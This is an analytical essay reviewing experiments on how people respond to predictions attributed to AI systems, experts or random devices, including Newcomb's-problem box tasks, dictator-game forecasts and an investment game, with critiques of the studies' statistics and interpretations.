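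The robot might have impressed people simply by seeming alive. In Study 2 (601 participants), Naito and Shirado therefore compared an "AI system" with a "random generator", each with and without a preliminary interaction. In the AI group with an interaction, participants exchanged eight rounds of messages with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. Naito and Shirado had instructed the chatbot to make people feel understood and predicted. It asked about their last expensive purchase and whether they would risk the item on a coin toss, then described their personality and said it knew what they would do next. In the random-generator group with an interaction, participants watched ten trial draws instead.

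| Study and predictor | Preliminary interaction | One-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, random wheel | Cursor over a picture of the wheel | 26.0% |
| Study 1, AI | Cursor over a robot | 41.0% |
| Study 2, random generator | None | 15.3% |
| Study 2, random generator | Ten trial draws | 15.3% |
| Study 2, AI | None | 45.0% |
| Study 2, AI | Chat with GPT-4.1 | 42.0% |

The chat made no detectable difference. This is surprising because the system had very little on which to base a prediction for participants who skipped the chat and went straight from the instructions to the boxes. Being told that an "AI system" had predicted their choice was apparently enough to produce the effect.

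Naito and Shirado pooled the two studies and found that the AI multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the number who one-box divided by the number who don't, so this does not mean that 3.39 times as many people one-boxed. The raw percentages give odds ratios of about 2 in Study 1 and 4.3 in Study 2, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. Most of the difference comes from the random groups, since the AI groups behaved similarly in both studies. People may have found it easier to imagine that a wheel indicated their choice than that a random generator did, but Naito and Shirado did not test this.

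They describe over 40 per cent of participants as treating the AI as a predictive authority. That figure includes people who would have one-boxed anyway, perhaps because they enjoy a gamble or misunderstood the task. If we subtract the one-boxing rate in the random groups, the AI accounts for the choices of about 15 people in 100 in Study 1 and 28 in Study 2.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the wheel is neither an AI nor a predictor. It therefore shows the effect of a supposed prediction, but not whether it matters that an AI made it. Testing that would require a predictor that is not an AI, such as the human expert Naito and Shirado used in some hypothetical scenarios.

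### What one-boxing cost, and whom the prediction fitted

No AI system predicted anything in these experiments. In Study 1, Naito and Shirado programmed the "AI" always to predict one-boxing, so the closed box always held $3. Every one-boxer in the AI group earned $3 but would have earned $4 by taking both boxes.

Naito and Shirado estimate that one-boxing reduced earnings by between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent. The two ends of the range come from two different programmed predictions, not from uncertainty about the result. Across the AI groups in both studies, 42.9 per cent of people one-boxed and each gave up $1, an average loss of 42.9 cents per person. If the AI always predicts one-boxing, a two-boxer earns $4, so the loss is 10.7 per cent. If it always predicts two-boxing, a two-boxer earns only $1, so the loss is 42.9 per cent.

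The AI accounts for only part of this loss, because 18 per cent of people in the random groups also gave up the dollar. The extra one-boxing in the AI groups cost about 25 cents per person, or 6 per cent of $4.

Whether the reaction made the prediction come true depended on which choice Naito and Shirado had programmed the AI to predict. In Study 1, the AI predicted one-boxing and was right for 41 people in 100. If the wheel group shows what people would otherwise have done, it would have been right for 26, so the reaction made the prediction come true for about 15 more. If they had programmed it to predict two-boxing and people had made the same choices, the reaction would have made it right for 59 people in 100 instead of 74.

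### Whether one-boxers reasoned evidentially

After choosing, but before learning what was in the closed box, participants in Study 2 estimated how often the AI would match their choice if they played 100 times. The average estimate was 62.1 per cent without the chat and 62.9 per cent with it, compared with about 50 per cent in the random groups. People thought the AI could predict them to some extent, although nobody had given them any evidence that it could.

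But 62 per cent is below the two-thirds threshold. At 62.5 per cent accuracy, the expected payoff under evidential reasoning is $1.88 for one box and $2.13 for both, so a typical participant who reasoned this way should still have taken both.

Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between one-boxers' and two-boxers' estimates of the AI's accuracy, either without the chat (p = 0.080) or with it (p = 0.634). If the average included a group who one-boxed because they put the accuracy well above two thirds, one-boxers would have given higher estimates.

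Naito and Shirado's question leaves a little room for the evidential explanation. They asked participants to estimate the AI's accuracy only for the choice they had made, but evidential reasoning requires an estimate for each choice. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the AI's accuracy for one-boxers and its accuracy for two-boxers add up to more than 133 per cent. A one-boxer who put the first at 62 per cent might have put the second at 75, for a total of 137 per cent.

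Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time. Neal thinks many people would still take one. Naito and Shirado's results support Neal. Many of their participants took one box even though the prize was only three times the sure sum, rather than a thousand times as in Nozick's problem.

Naito and Shirado add a second quantity, internal coherence, to explain why people with similar beliefs chose differently. They suppose that a participant anticipates making a certain choice, which the AI may have predicted. Perceived predictiveness is how likely the participant thinks it is that the AI predicted this anticipated choice correctly. Internal coherence is how far the participant expects to act as anticipated. Somebody might be sure that the AI had detected their intention but see their actual choice as unconnected with it. The choice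 would then be no evidence of what was in the box, so they should take both boxes.

In their mathematical model, coherence is a number *q* between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of evidential reasoning. When *q* is 0, one-boxing is always worth *S* (here, one dollar) less than two-boxing. When *q* is 1, one-boxing is worth 2*pL* − *L* − *S* more than two-boxing, or 6*p* − 4 dollars here, which is positive only when *p* is above the two-thirds threshold. For values of *q* in between, the model mixes the two kinds of reasoning.

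The model can still produce one-boxing below the threshold, because people in it sometimes choose the worse option, especially when the two options are close in value. For a causal reasoner, one-boxing is a dollar worse. For an evidential reasoner who thinks the AI is 62.5 per cent accurate, it is only 25 cents worse, so the model predicts that this person will one-box more often. But such a person is close to indifferent, which is different from being convinced that the AI already knows what they will do.

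Naito and Shirado found that the mixed model fitted the choices in Study 2 best, with a purely evidential model a close second and a purely causal one clearly worse. The causal model gives everybody the same probability of one-boxing whether they face an AI or a random generator, so it was bound to fit badly once the two groups behaved differently. Its poor fit therefore adds little evidence beyond the percentages.

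Naito and Shirado could not directly measure whether the AI made people more coherent, which would have been more informative. Because each participant chose only once, the researchers estimated one value of *q* for all the AI groups and another for all the random groups. The estimates were 0.68 and 0.44, with an 82.6 per cent probability that the AI value was really higher. They acknowledge that this falls short of the usual 95 per cent.

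The random groups could hardly have settled the matter. At *p* = 0.5, the evidential formula 2*pL* − *L* − *S* reduces to −*S*, which is the causal answer. Coherence therefore makes no difference to what people should do if they think a device is no better than chance, and their choices reveal almost nothing about whether they are coherent in this sense. As a result, the plausible values of *q* in the random groups ranged from 0.08 to 0.84. A better comparison would use a predictor that people consider as accurate as the AI but think about differently.

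### Other reasons to take one box

Some participants may have suspected that the contents of the closed box weren't fixed before they chose. Shafir and Tversky had people state their choice to a person in charge before they touched the keyboard, supposedly so that the program could not change its guess. Naito and Shirado's online participants had only the instructions to rely on, and could easily have imagined that the software filled the box after they clicked. Such a suspicion would make one-boxing sensible on purely causal grounds.

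*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes a related argument by the philosopher Ninan that even a small suspicion that the choice controls the contents can justify one-boxing. With Nozick's sums, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. With Naito and Shirado's, the chance has to be above one in three, since the participant risks a sure dollar to gain two. Their small prize makes this explanation less likely, though it doesn't rule it out for participants who strongly distrusted the set-up. An experimenter could test it by showing people a sealed physical box before they choose.

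Uncertainty alone cannot explain the effect. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people take only the closed box because they fail to think through what might be in it. If that were the whole explanation, the random generator should have had the same effect as the AI, because it left people equally uncertain. Something about being predicted must have made it harder to see that taking both boxes always pays more.

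Participants gave quite different reasons for their choices. One wrote that, assuming the AI was highly accurate, the only way to earn more was to "suppress my desire for security and commit fully to Box B". This is almost exactly how philosophers describe evidential reasoning. But of the six answers that Naito and Shirado print as representative of one-boxers, three describe trying to outwit the AI. These participants expected it to predict that they would make the cautious choice and take both boxes, so they took only Box B.

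This is the worst possible plan for making money, because if the AI has predicted two-boxing, the closed box is empty and a person who takes it alone gets nothing. The participants who tried this may have misunderstood the payoffs, despite passing the comprehension check, or may have been willing to give up a dollar to surprise the AI. One explained that the AI would have seen from the chat that they disliked risk. This is close to the situation Ahmed imagined for Shafir and Tversky's experiment, in which people infer the prediction from what they know about themselves. Their final choice then gives them no further evidence about the prediction, so by evidential reasoning they should take both boxes.

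Naito and Shirado do not report how many one-boxers thought like this. If many did, part of the effect comes from people who were resisting the prediction, although the percentages count them together with people who accepted it. Resistance can also lead to two-boxing. The novelist Isaac Asimov wrote to Gardner's column in favour of taking both boxes as a gesture of free will, though he fully expected to lose the million. A person's choice of boxes therefore does not show whether they accepted the prediction or resisted it.

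The two-boxers whom Naito and Shirado quote mostly said that they had ignored the AI. That fits causal reasoning, but also a simple liking for a guaranteed dollar. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* gives another reason not to equate ordinary two-boxers with causal decision theorists. A causal theorist thinks two-boxing is the right choice, but would be pleased to learn that they had one-boxed, since it would mean that they were probably rich. In the second game-show study, 56 of the 61 two-boxers said they would prefer to find out that they had two-boxed.

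### Five rounds with the same prediction

In Study 4, Naito and Shirado had 201 people play five rounds, with the "AI system" label but no chat. After each round, participants learned what the AI had predicted and what they had won. The AI always predicted one-boxing for one group and two-boxing for the other. Participants did not know that the prediction was fixed. Their bonus was their average winnings over the rounds.

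About half of the participants one-boxed in the first round. When the AI always predicted one-boxing, that proportion stayed roughly the same. When it always predicted two-boxing, the proportion who one-boxed fell to 30.6 per cent by the last round. This fall raised overall accuracy from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, a rise that Naito and Shirado describe as self-fulfilling.

But where the AI always predicted two-boxing, the closed box was always empty, so participants earned a dollar by taking both boxes and nothing by taking only the closed one. After a round or two, most people would switch to both boxes whether an AI, a wheel or a research assistant had left the closed box empty. The AI's accuracy rose as participants switched, but its predictions need not have influenced them.

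In the other group, the closed box always held $3, so two-boxers earned $4 and one-boxers $3. If people had worked out what each choice would have paid, they should have switched to taking both boxes here too, but they did not. This gives some support to Naito and Shirado's interpretation, because something seems to have kept people one-boxing even though it cost them a dollar a round.

A simpler kind of learning would also explain both groups' results. People may repeat a choice that won them money and abandon one that won them nothing. When the closed box is always full, one-boxers and two-boxers both win money, so neither has a reason to change. When it is always empty, only the one-boxers win nothing, so they switch. The share of one-boxers would then stay flat in the first group and fall in the second, even if nobody thought about the AI after the first round.

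Changes in people's beliefs also fit learning from payoffs better than evidential reasoning. Naito and Shirado report that people's average estimate of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 57.6 per cent, but their regression shows that the groups moved in opposite directions. The estimate rose from about 56 to 60 per cent where the AI always predicted two-boxing, and fell from about 59 to 54 per cent where it always predicted one-boxing. Under evidential reasoning, more faith in the predictor is a reason to one-box, yet one-boxing declined in the group whose faith grew and held steady in the other. However, the shifts are small and the estimates all stayed below the two-thirds threshold, so they could not have changed what a careful evidential reasoner should do.

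To count as self-fulfilling, a prediction must also be one that would otherwise have failed. The closest available evidence of what people do without a prediction comes from the random-generator condition of Study 2, which Naito and Shirado use as a baseline. About 85 per cent of people in that condition took both boxes, so a prediction of two-boxing would have been right about that often if nobody had mentioned an AI. In Study 4 it was right about half the time in the first of five rounds and 69 per cent of the time in the last. Compared with that baseline, the supposed AI made the prediction less accurate, even in the last round.

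The prediction of one-boxing was more plausibly self-fulfilling. It would have been right for about 15 per cent of people in the random-generator condition, and it was right for about half of the participants throughout Study 4. For roughly a third of the group, it seems to have come true because they thought an AI had predicted their choice. This happened in the first round, before they had seen any prediction, and the rising accuracy figure does not reflect it.

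Naito and Shirado also stress that one-boxing in the other group was still twice as common in the last round as in the random-generator condition, even after the AI had failed five times in a row. But participants had seen at most four failures before their fifth choice, and only those who had one-boxed every time had seen that many, because anyone who took both boxes saw the AI predict correctly.

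The comparison with Study 2 is also imperfect, because its participants chose only once. Study 4 had no group that played five rounds without an AI. Naito and Shirado explain that a random generator could not express the same expectation every round unless they deceived participants about its being random. But they could have used a different control. They could have told a third group that the experimenters had filled the boxes from a list drawn up in advance, with no prediction involved, and then left the closed box empty every round or filled it every round. If one-boxing had changed in the same way in that group, the changes over the five rounds would have had nothing to do with being predicted.

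## The case that people resist being predicted

Some participants in the two-box experiments said they had picked their box to surprise the AI. If that impulse is common, telling people what they will do should make them less likely to do it. An employee who sees a high score might slack off to prove the software wrong. The main modern evidence comes from Gorny and colleagues. Their participants reacted to a forecast, but it is doubtful that they were defying it.

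### Reactance and the threat in a forecast

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. It assumes that people believe they have particular freedoms, not that they want to be free in everything. Under the theory, as *New Directions in Reactance Research* summarises it, their reactance depends on how serious the threat to a freedom is and how much that freedom matters to them. An employee who has always set their own hours will resent a fixed timetable more than a colleague who never had that choice.

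Bans, orders and pushy advice obviously threaten people's freedom to choose. It is less clear why anybody should mind a forecast, which doesn't restrict them or tell them what to do. Gorny and colleagues accept that a fully rational person wouldn't mind, because they would know better if the forecast were wrong and were going to do the same thing anyway if it were right. But a correct forecast may threaten the feeling that the choice was theirs, since a person who does exactly what a computer predicted may wonder whether they decided anything.

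Gorny and colleagues turn this into a small mathematical model. A person chooses an amount *x*, such as the share of some money to give away, and their overall satisfaction is

*U* = *u*(*x*) − *αx* + *v*(*p*).

Here *u*(*x*) is the satisfaction they get from giving and *αx* is what giving costs them. The last term, *v*(*p*), is the satisfaction they get from believing they have free will, where *p* is how probable they think it is that they do. Without a forecast, their choice doesn't affect *p*, so they pick the amount that best balances the first two terms.

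Suppose people would most like to give 40 per cent, and a forecast tells them they will give 40 per cent. In the model, people treat a choice close to the forecast as a sign that they are predictable, and a choice far from it as a sign that they are free, so giving 40 per cent would weaken their belief in their own free will. They therefore depart from the forecast and give, say, 37 or 43 per cent, which protects that belief and is still close to the amount they like best.

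This is the evidential reasoning of Newcomb's problem, used against the predictor. Giving 43 per cent is reassuring evidence that a person is free, but it doesn't make them free, because that was already settled.

The model has some gaps. In it, people depart from a correct forecast only if even a small departure reassures them that they are free. If giving 41 instead of 40 is almost no evidence of freedom, they may as well give 40. The model also leaves the direction open, since 37 and 43 are equally good evidence. Gorny and colleagues expect people with a stronger belief in free will to react more, but someone completely certain of it has nothing to gain by reacting, because no choice could make them more certain. Gorny and colleagues asked participants how strongly they believed in free will, but used the answers only to adjust their estimates. Checking whether stronger believers reacted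 more to the forecast would have tested the model more directly.

### The experiment

Gorny and colleagues recruited 754 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific. Participants first answered questions about themselves, including their age, education, income, religion and number of siblings. Each then decided how much of 200 points, worth £2, to send to a stranger, and the computer picked at random whose decision in each pair would count.

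All participants read that an AI tool had learned from roughly 15,700 earlier decisions and was about 85.1 per cent more accurate than a random guess. One group then saw a forecast, such as "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points". A second group read that they would receive no forecast. In the third group, whether participants saw a forecast depended on a "human expert" who had tried the tool beforehand. Some read that the expert had found it helpful, and saw their forecast. Others read that the expert had not found it helpful and that they would therefore not see one.

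The researchers deceived nobody, so the forecasts and the experts were real, but both were less impressive than they sounded. The experts were three people who used AI tools at least once a week, and two of them approved the tool. The tool was right 61.7 per cent of the time on test data. A random choice among the three ranges would be right a third of the time, so the tool did 85 per cent better than chance. But by the researchers' rough count, about 70 per cent of the earlier decisions were in the middle range, so a tool that always forecast the middle range would have been right more often.

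In practice, it assigned 710 of the 754 participants to the middle range. People who saw a "personalized prediction" had no way of knowing that almost everybody else's was the same, so they may well have felt singled out. But the experiment can't show how people react to different forecasts, because the forecasts hardly varied.

| Group | Average share sent | Average distance from the predicted range (percentage points) | Forecast correct |
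|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 35.8% | −2.9 | 59% |
| Forecast from the AI tool | 31.5% | −4.3 | 63% |
| Forecast approved by an expert | 31.7% | −4.2 | 64% |
| Forecast withheld by an expert | 29.1% | −6.9 | 54% |

The tool made a forecast for everyone, including people who never saw theirs, so its accuracy can be compared across all the groups. The percentages in the last column can be calculated from the separate averages that Gorny and colleagues report for people who fell inside their predicted range and people who fell outside it.

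People who saw a forecast straight from the tool sent 31.5 per cent of the money, while people who saw no forecast sent 35.8 per cent. The difference is about nine pence, and chance alone would rarely produce one that large (p = 0.019). An expert's approval of the tool had no detectable effect.

Before collecting the data, Gorny and colleagues registered a more specific hypothesis, that a forecast would move people away from what it predicted. To test it, they measured how far each gift was from the nearest amount in the predicted range, counting a gift inside the range as zero and a gift below it as negative. On average, people who saw the tool's forecast gave 1.4 points further below their range than people who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from 3.6 points further below to 0.7 points closer, so the experiment doesn't rule out modest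 defiance.

Showing people the forecast changed their behaviour but did not make the forecast wrong more often. It was right for about 59 per cent of those who saw no forecast and 63 per cent of those who saw one from the tool. That four-point gap is too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size, so there is no clear evidence that the forecast fulfilled itself either.

### Giving less inside the range

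Most of the evidence for a reaction comes from people whose behaviour the tool forecast correctly. Among them, those who saw no forecast sent 46.8 per cent on average, and those who saw the tool's forecast sent 41.4 per cent.

This is hard to reconcile with the theory of reactance. An average of 46.8 per cent suggests that many of these people were splitting the money equally, and 100 points was the top of the middle range. Anyone who wanted to prove the tool wrong could have done so for one penny by sending 101 points instead of 100. Sending 85 points left the forecast correct. In the model, people gain from departing from a forecast because doing so is evidence of their freedom, but moving within the range the tool announced provides no such evidence.

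Anchoring could explain the fall better. Gifts fell from 46.8 to 41.4 per cent, towards the middle of the range, which is about 75 points, or 37.5 per cent. Somebody who had planned an equal split might read "between 51 and 100" and realise that giving 80 would be normal.

Answers to a later question also fit this explanation. Gorny and colleagues asked people how much they had taken the forecast into account, or would have if they had seen one. Among people who gave an amount within their predicted range, those who reported more influence gave less. Among people outside the range, most of whom gave less than predicted, those who reported more influence gave more. In both groups, the people who reported more influence were therefore closer to the middle of the range, whereas people who resented the forecast should have been further from it. However, many answers were hypothetical, and people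 may have adjusted them to fit what they had just done.

Other results count against anchoring. Among people whose forecast was wrong, the average gift was 20.2 per cent without a forecast and 14.7 per cent with one. The lower figure is further from the middle range, though the difference between the two was only significant at the 10 per cent level. Forecasts also had no detectable effect on what participants thought other people gave or considered appropriate. If the range had worked as a hint about normal behaviour, those beliefs should have shifted.

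These comparisons are all less reliable than the one between whole groups, because they sort people by what they did after seeing the forecast. A person who would have sent 40 points but sends 60 after seeing the forecast moves from the "wrong" group into the "right" one and lowers that group's average, despite being more generous. Only the overall fall from 35.8 to 31.5 per cent avoids this problem, and it doesn't show why people gave less.

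### People who dislike being told what to do

The best evidence for reactance in this experiment comes from differences between people. After the decision, participants rated how much they agreed with 11 statements, such as "I resist the attempts of others to influence me". These ratings measured trait reactance, a lasting tendency to resist influence. Gorny and colleagues separately analyzed the 346 people who scored above the median for their group.

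Gorny and colleagues estimate that these people fell roughly 3.8 percentage points further below their predicted range when they saw a forecast than similarly reactant people who saw none. Those whose forecast came straight from the tool averaged 5.2 points below the range, compared with 1.6 points for those who saw no forecast. The forecast made almost no difference among the other 408 participants.

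Much of this pattern comes from the people who saw no forecast, although it looks like what reactance theory predicts. In that group, the more reactant participants were 1.6 points below their range and the less reactant ones were 3.9 points below. Among people who saw the tool's forecast, the averages were 5.2 and 3.6 points below, so the more reactant participants were only slightly further from their range than the others. The effect looks large because reactant people without a forecast happened to stay unusually close to their range, which the theory doesn't explain.

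Finding a significant effect in one half of the sample but not in the other also doesn't show that the two effects differ. The estimates are 3.9 points apart, and the published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way, so the difference could be due to chance.

### When the expert withheld the forecast

People sent the least, 29.1 per cent, when an expert had decided not to show them the forecast. That was about 6.7 percentage points less than people sent after simply reading that they would receive no prediction. Defiance of the forecast can't explain this, because they never saw it.

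Hearing about the tool does not by itself explain why people became less generous, because the comparison group had also heard about it, including the 15,700 decisions and the accuracy figure. The difference was that a human expert had judged the tool unhelpful and withheld the forecast. Gorny and colleagues suggest that people were responding to unkindness with unkindness. If so, they directed it at a stranger who had nothing to do with the decision. Reactance is another possibility, since the expert had removed an option that participants might have wanted. But that would be a reaction to someone's control over information, and would not show that people mind being predicted.

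This result makes the main one harder to interpret. If a sentence about an expert can lower giving by more than an actual forecast does, some of the fall among people who saw forecasts may have come from the messages around the forecasts, such as the button people pressed to generate a "personalized prediction". An experimenter could test this by adding a group that plays the game without hearing about any tool. The group without a forecast gave more than the 28 per cent that Gorny and colleagues cite as the average for dictator games, but this may have nothing to do with AI, because people tend to be more generous when they don't yet know which role they will have.

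The withheld-forecast result is also the least certain of the main findings. Judging by the published averages, the withheld-forecast group had only about 65 people. It gave 2.6 points less than people who saw an expert-approved forecast, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.375).

### An older experiment with clearer defiance

In 1975, a Canadian team, Hannah, Hannah and Wattie, reported something closer to real defiance in *Arousal of Psychological Reactance as a Consequence of Predicting an Individual's Behaviour*. In Gorny and colleagues' summary of the experiment, participants took a personality test and then repeatedly chose which of two card designs they preferred. Partway through, they were told that the test had predicted their remaining choices with low, medium or high accuracy. Those told that the accuracy was medium or high went against the predictions more often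 than those told it was low.

This fits reactance well, because a predictor that is usually right threatens people's sense of freedom more than one that is usually wrong. It also counts against the idea that people follow a prediction more closely the more they trust it. Each choice had only two options, so nobody could react to a prediction and still do what was predicted, as participants in Gorny and colleagues' study could.

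But the researchers had invented the predictions and their accuracy, so some participants may have disbelieved them or guessed their purpose. Participants were also paid the same amount whatever they chose, so they lost nothing by picking the design they liked slightly less. People with no strong preference between two patterns might go against a prediction for fun, but they might not do so if a month's wages were at stake.

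In *The effect of implied threats to behavioural freedoms*, a master's thesis that Ted Hannah supervised at the same university, Eyres ran two experiments on messages that threatened people's freedom to hold an opinion. The main analysis of the first did not find the shift away from the message that reactance theory predicts. The messages were meant to persuade people, not to forecast what they would do, but the experiments show that a threat to freedom doesn't reliably provoke the opposite response.

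Gorny and colleagues think that their experiment underestimates the effect. More than a third of their forecasts were wrong, and they assume that a correct forecast provokes a stronger reaction. To illustrate this, they repeatedly drew random samples of about 62 per cent of the people who had seen forecasts, and in the most extreme samples the effect reached about 10 points. But a random sample doesn't pick out the people whose forecasts were correct, so the extreme results only show how much the estimate depends on who is included. Their other argument, that an exact forecast would probably feel more intrusive than a vague one like "between 51 and 100", is more persuasive.

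No journal appears to have published the 2024 paper yet. Gorny's staff page at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (*Paul Matthias Gorny*) lists it as under review with a new title, *Predicting Generosity*. On a personal website, Gorny summarises the revised paper without mentioning reactance and lists another study with Strobel, for which they are still gathering data. No one seems to have independently repeated the experiment.

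### Why the two games gave different results

In Bauer and Gill's investment game, people moved towards a forecast whether it was favourable or unfavourable. The dictator game can look like the opposite result partly because its forecasts took a different form. The investment-game forecast had a single boundary, at 10 units, so a rise or fall in repayments was clearly a move towards the forecast or away from it. The usual forecast in the dictator game was a range, from 25 to 50 per cent of the money. The average gift fell from 35.8 to 31.5 per cent, which is still within that range, so the fall was neither towards the forecast nor away from it.

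The other player also had a different role. A borrower returns money to somebody who has taken a risk on them, and may treat the forecast as a clue to what that person expects. If so, a favourable forecast raises the amount the borrower would feel guilty about not returning. In the dictator game, the recipient has risked nothing and doesn't know about the forecast, so a generous forecast creates no obligation. This could explain why middle-range forecasts didn't raise the gifts of people who gave little, but it doesn't explain why average giving fell.

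A third difference could have caused a real conflict between the results. The dictators saw one forecast, worded "You will send", from a tool whose accuracy was stressed twice in the instructions. The borrowers did not know how accurate their forecasts were, and they chose a response to each of two possible forecasts before learning which one was theirs. People are unlikely to feel insulted by a forecast that may not apply to them, so if resistance depends on being told flatly what one is about to do, the investment game would probably not have shown it.

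The two experiments also suggest different effects of correct forecasts. Bauer and Gill found that these had little effect on anyone, whereas the model of reactance covers only people who depart from a forecast because it is correct. An experiment could use this disagreement to distinguish the two explanations. Participants would first play several rounds without a forecast to establish how much they usually give. Some would then see a forecast of an exact amount, either equal to their usual amount, well above it or well below it, while others would see no forecast. The researchers could do this honestly by telling people that the forecast came from one of several tools of varying quality.

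If people anchor on forecasts, a correct figure should not change the amount they give, and a wrong one should raise or lower it. If they resist, they should change their amount more after seeing a correct figure than people who saw no forecast do. The researchers would have to measure the size of each change regardless of direction, because some people would resist by giving more and others by giving less, and the average might not move.

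Half the participants could play the dictator game and half the investment game, with the same wording for both. If high forecasts raised payments only in the investment game, the other player's expectations would be the likely reason. Suppose instead that people in both games moved towards a forecast given as an exact figure, and that another group of dictators gave less after reading "between 51 and 100". The width of their range would then probably explain the drop in giving that Gorny and colleagues found, and there would be little reason to call it resistance.

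## Whether it matters that the predictor is an AI, and that people believe it

The experiments so far used an algorithm or a supposed AI, but people might react in the same way to a forecast from a person. Gorny and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because its human experts only approved or withheld a tool's forecasts. Bauer and Gill did include human forecasters, and the algorithm had the larger effect in one part of their experiment. Naito and Shirado also included them, and found a larger effect for the human expert.

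### Experts and an algorithm in the investment game

In two of Bauer and Gill's groups, the predictions came from "human experts", who were researchers in psychology, economics and information systems. As with the algorithm, one group knew the investor had seen the prediction and the other knew the investor had not.

Bauer and Gill asked 35 researchers to judge 15 fictitious borrowers each before the online experiment, because the researchers could not assess hundreds of borrowers while it ran. The researchers used the same 12 traits as the random forest. Bauer and Gill then trained a decision tree, a simple set of branching rules, to imitate those judgements. Borrowers read that independent experts had defined the rule behind their prediction.

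| Prediction | Investor had seen it | Repaid (algorithm) | Repaid (experts) | Borrowers' guess at what the investor expected (algorithm) | The same guess (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | No | 13.22 | 13.58 | 13.96 | 14.44 |
| More than 10 | Yes | 13.45 | 13.77 | 13.76 | 13.77 |
| 10 or less | No | 10.45 | 10.74 | 9.14 | 10.27 |
| 10 or less | Yes | 9.13 | 12.03 | 5.79 | 6.37 |

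The source made little difference to the effect of favourable predictions, or of unfavourable predictions that the investor had not seen. If anchoring causes these effects, it doesn't depend on the forecaster being an AI.

The source did matter when the investor had seen an unfavourable prediction and invested anyway. Borrowers then returned 9.13 units on average if the prediction came from the algorithm and 12.03 if it came from the experts. The experts' figure is close to the 12.15 units that borrowers returned with no prediction. Borrowers with an unfavourable prediction from the experts also returned more when the investor had seen it (12.03 units) than when only the borrower had (10.74), which was not the case with the algorithm. However, chance could explain a difference of that size in groups of about 100 people.

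### Second-order algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. Bauer and Gill use "second-order algorithm aversion" for the belief that other people have this reluctance. In their study, borrowers thought investors would expect the experts to be right 73.1 per cent of the time and the algorithm 63.6 per cent. (The article prints these figures in the opposite order, but its argument only makes sense this way round.) Borrowers themselves put the accuracy of both at about 63 per cent.

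Bauer and Gill think this belief explains the gap in repayments. An investor who ignores a forecast they trust is taking a bigger risk, so the borrower is more likely to see the investment as a kindness to repay, whereas someone who ignores an algorithm may just not think much of algorithms. Borrowers' answers to a later questionnaire fit this explanation. Those whose investor had seen an expert's prediction agreed most strongly that investing despite a bad forecast shows real trust, which they ought to reward.

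The borrowers were wrong about the investors, who expected the experts to be right 66 per cent of the time and the algorithm 66.9 per cent. Investors also did not follow either source significantly more often than the other. With only 25 investors, the experiment may have been too small to detect a slight preference, but their answers show no sign of the ten-point gap that borrowers imagined. Bauer and Gill did not test whether telling borrowers how much investors really trusted the algorithm would make them return more after an ignored warning, as it should if their explanation is right.

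The comparison with experts also creates a problem for Bauer and Gill's main theory, in which scores affect repayments by changing what borrowers think the investor expects. After an ignored warning, borrowers thought the investor expected very little back. Their guesses averaged 5.79 units when the warning came from the algorithm and 6.37 when it came from the experts, which is not a significant difference, yet their repayments differed by almost three units. Something other than these beliefs must have affected how much they returned. A wish to repay kindness would explain the gap, but that is a different motive from guilt about disappointing somebody.

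Bauer and Gill also suggest that people may be keener to prove human critics wrong than software. That would be a form of the resistance that Gorny and colleagues were looking for. However, borrowers did not defy the experts when the investor had not seen the prediction. They returned 10.74 units, less than borrowers returned without any prediction. If defiance explains the 12.03 units, it must depend on somebody else knowing what the experts had said.

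Borrowers in this experiment read that the "human" forecast came from a predefined rule, which implies that no expert had looked at their answers. The experiment therefore compares a rule that a machine had learned with one that experts had supposedly written. People might react more strongly to a forecast from somebody who had interviewed them, either living up to it or defying it.

### Newcomb's problem in everyday stories

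In Study 3, Naito and Shirado turned Newcomb's problem into three stories. Each of the 303 participants read one story with no predictor, one with an AI predictor and one with a human expert as the predictor, and the researchers varied which story had which predictor. Participants received a fixed payment regardless of their choices.

In one story, the participant is looking for a job and likes two companies equally. They have already interviewed at Company XYZ, which uses either an AI system or a personnel manager to predict whether candidates will go on to interview elsewhere, and makes offers only to those it predicts will not. XYZ has already made its decision and nothing the participant does can change it, but they won't hear the result for two weeks. Company ABC now invites them to an interview, and they must accept or decline.

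Declining is equivalent to taking one box. It gives up a real opportunity and cannot affect XYZ's decision, but candidates with an offer from XYZ were predicted to decline. The other stories are similar. A mobile phone company gives a cheap plan to customers it predicts will use little data, and then offers everyone a free data coupon. A freelancing platform gives priority for a well-paid task to people it predicts will not also apply for a worse-paid one.

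About 32 participants (10.6 per cent) made the one-box choice with no predictor, about 81 (26.7 per cent) with an AI and about 111 (36.6 per cent) with a human expert. Each participant chose once in each condition. The odds of a one-box choice were 1.67 times as high with the human expert as with the AI (p = 0.032).

This doesn't necessarily mean people thought the human was better at predicting them. One participant wrote that they would not want to work for a company that used AI this way. Someone with that view has good reason to accept the other interview, even if they are sure the AI predicted them correctly. A human manager might also make people feel they owe the company some loyalty, or worry that the manager will find out about the other interview. None of these issues arose with the closed box.

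Some participants seem to have misread the stories. One explained that the AI "will screen me out" for applying to both tasks, although the story made clear that the screening was over. This person was reasoning causally about a situation in which their choice still mattered. The wording may also have blurred the comparison between AI and human predictors. The published text of the freelancing story mentions "this AI system" in the part common to both versions, so participants with a human predictor may have read about an AI as well.

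The 10.6 per cent figure is also a poor baseline for measuring the effect of being predicted. The job story without a predictor never links the offer to whether candidates interview elsewhere, so declining the interview has no obvious benefit. The version with a predictor adds that link, and participants may have reacted to it as well as to the prediction.

Neither study shows that AI predictors generally influence people more than human predictors do. In the investment game, the algorithm had a clearly larger effect in only one of four situations, probably because of what borrowers assumed about the investor. In the stories, the AI had a smaller effect than the human predictor, perhaps because some people objected to companies using AI. A better test would be the paid box task with a human expert in place of the AI, since participants would have no investor to make assumptions about and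 no employer to disapprove of. Naito and Shirado did not run that test.

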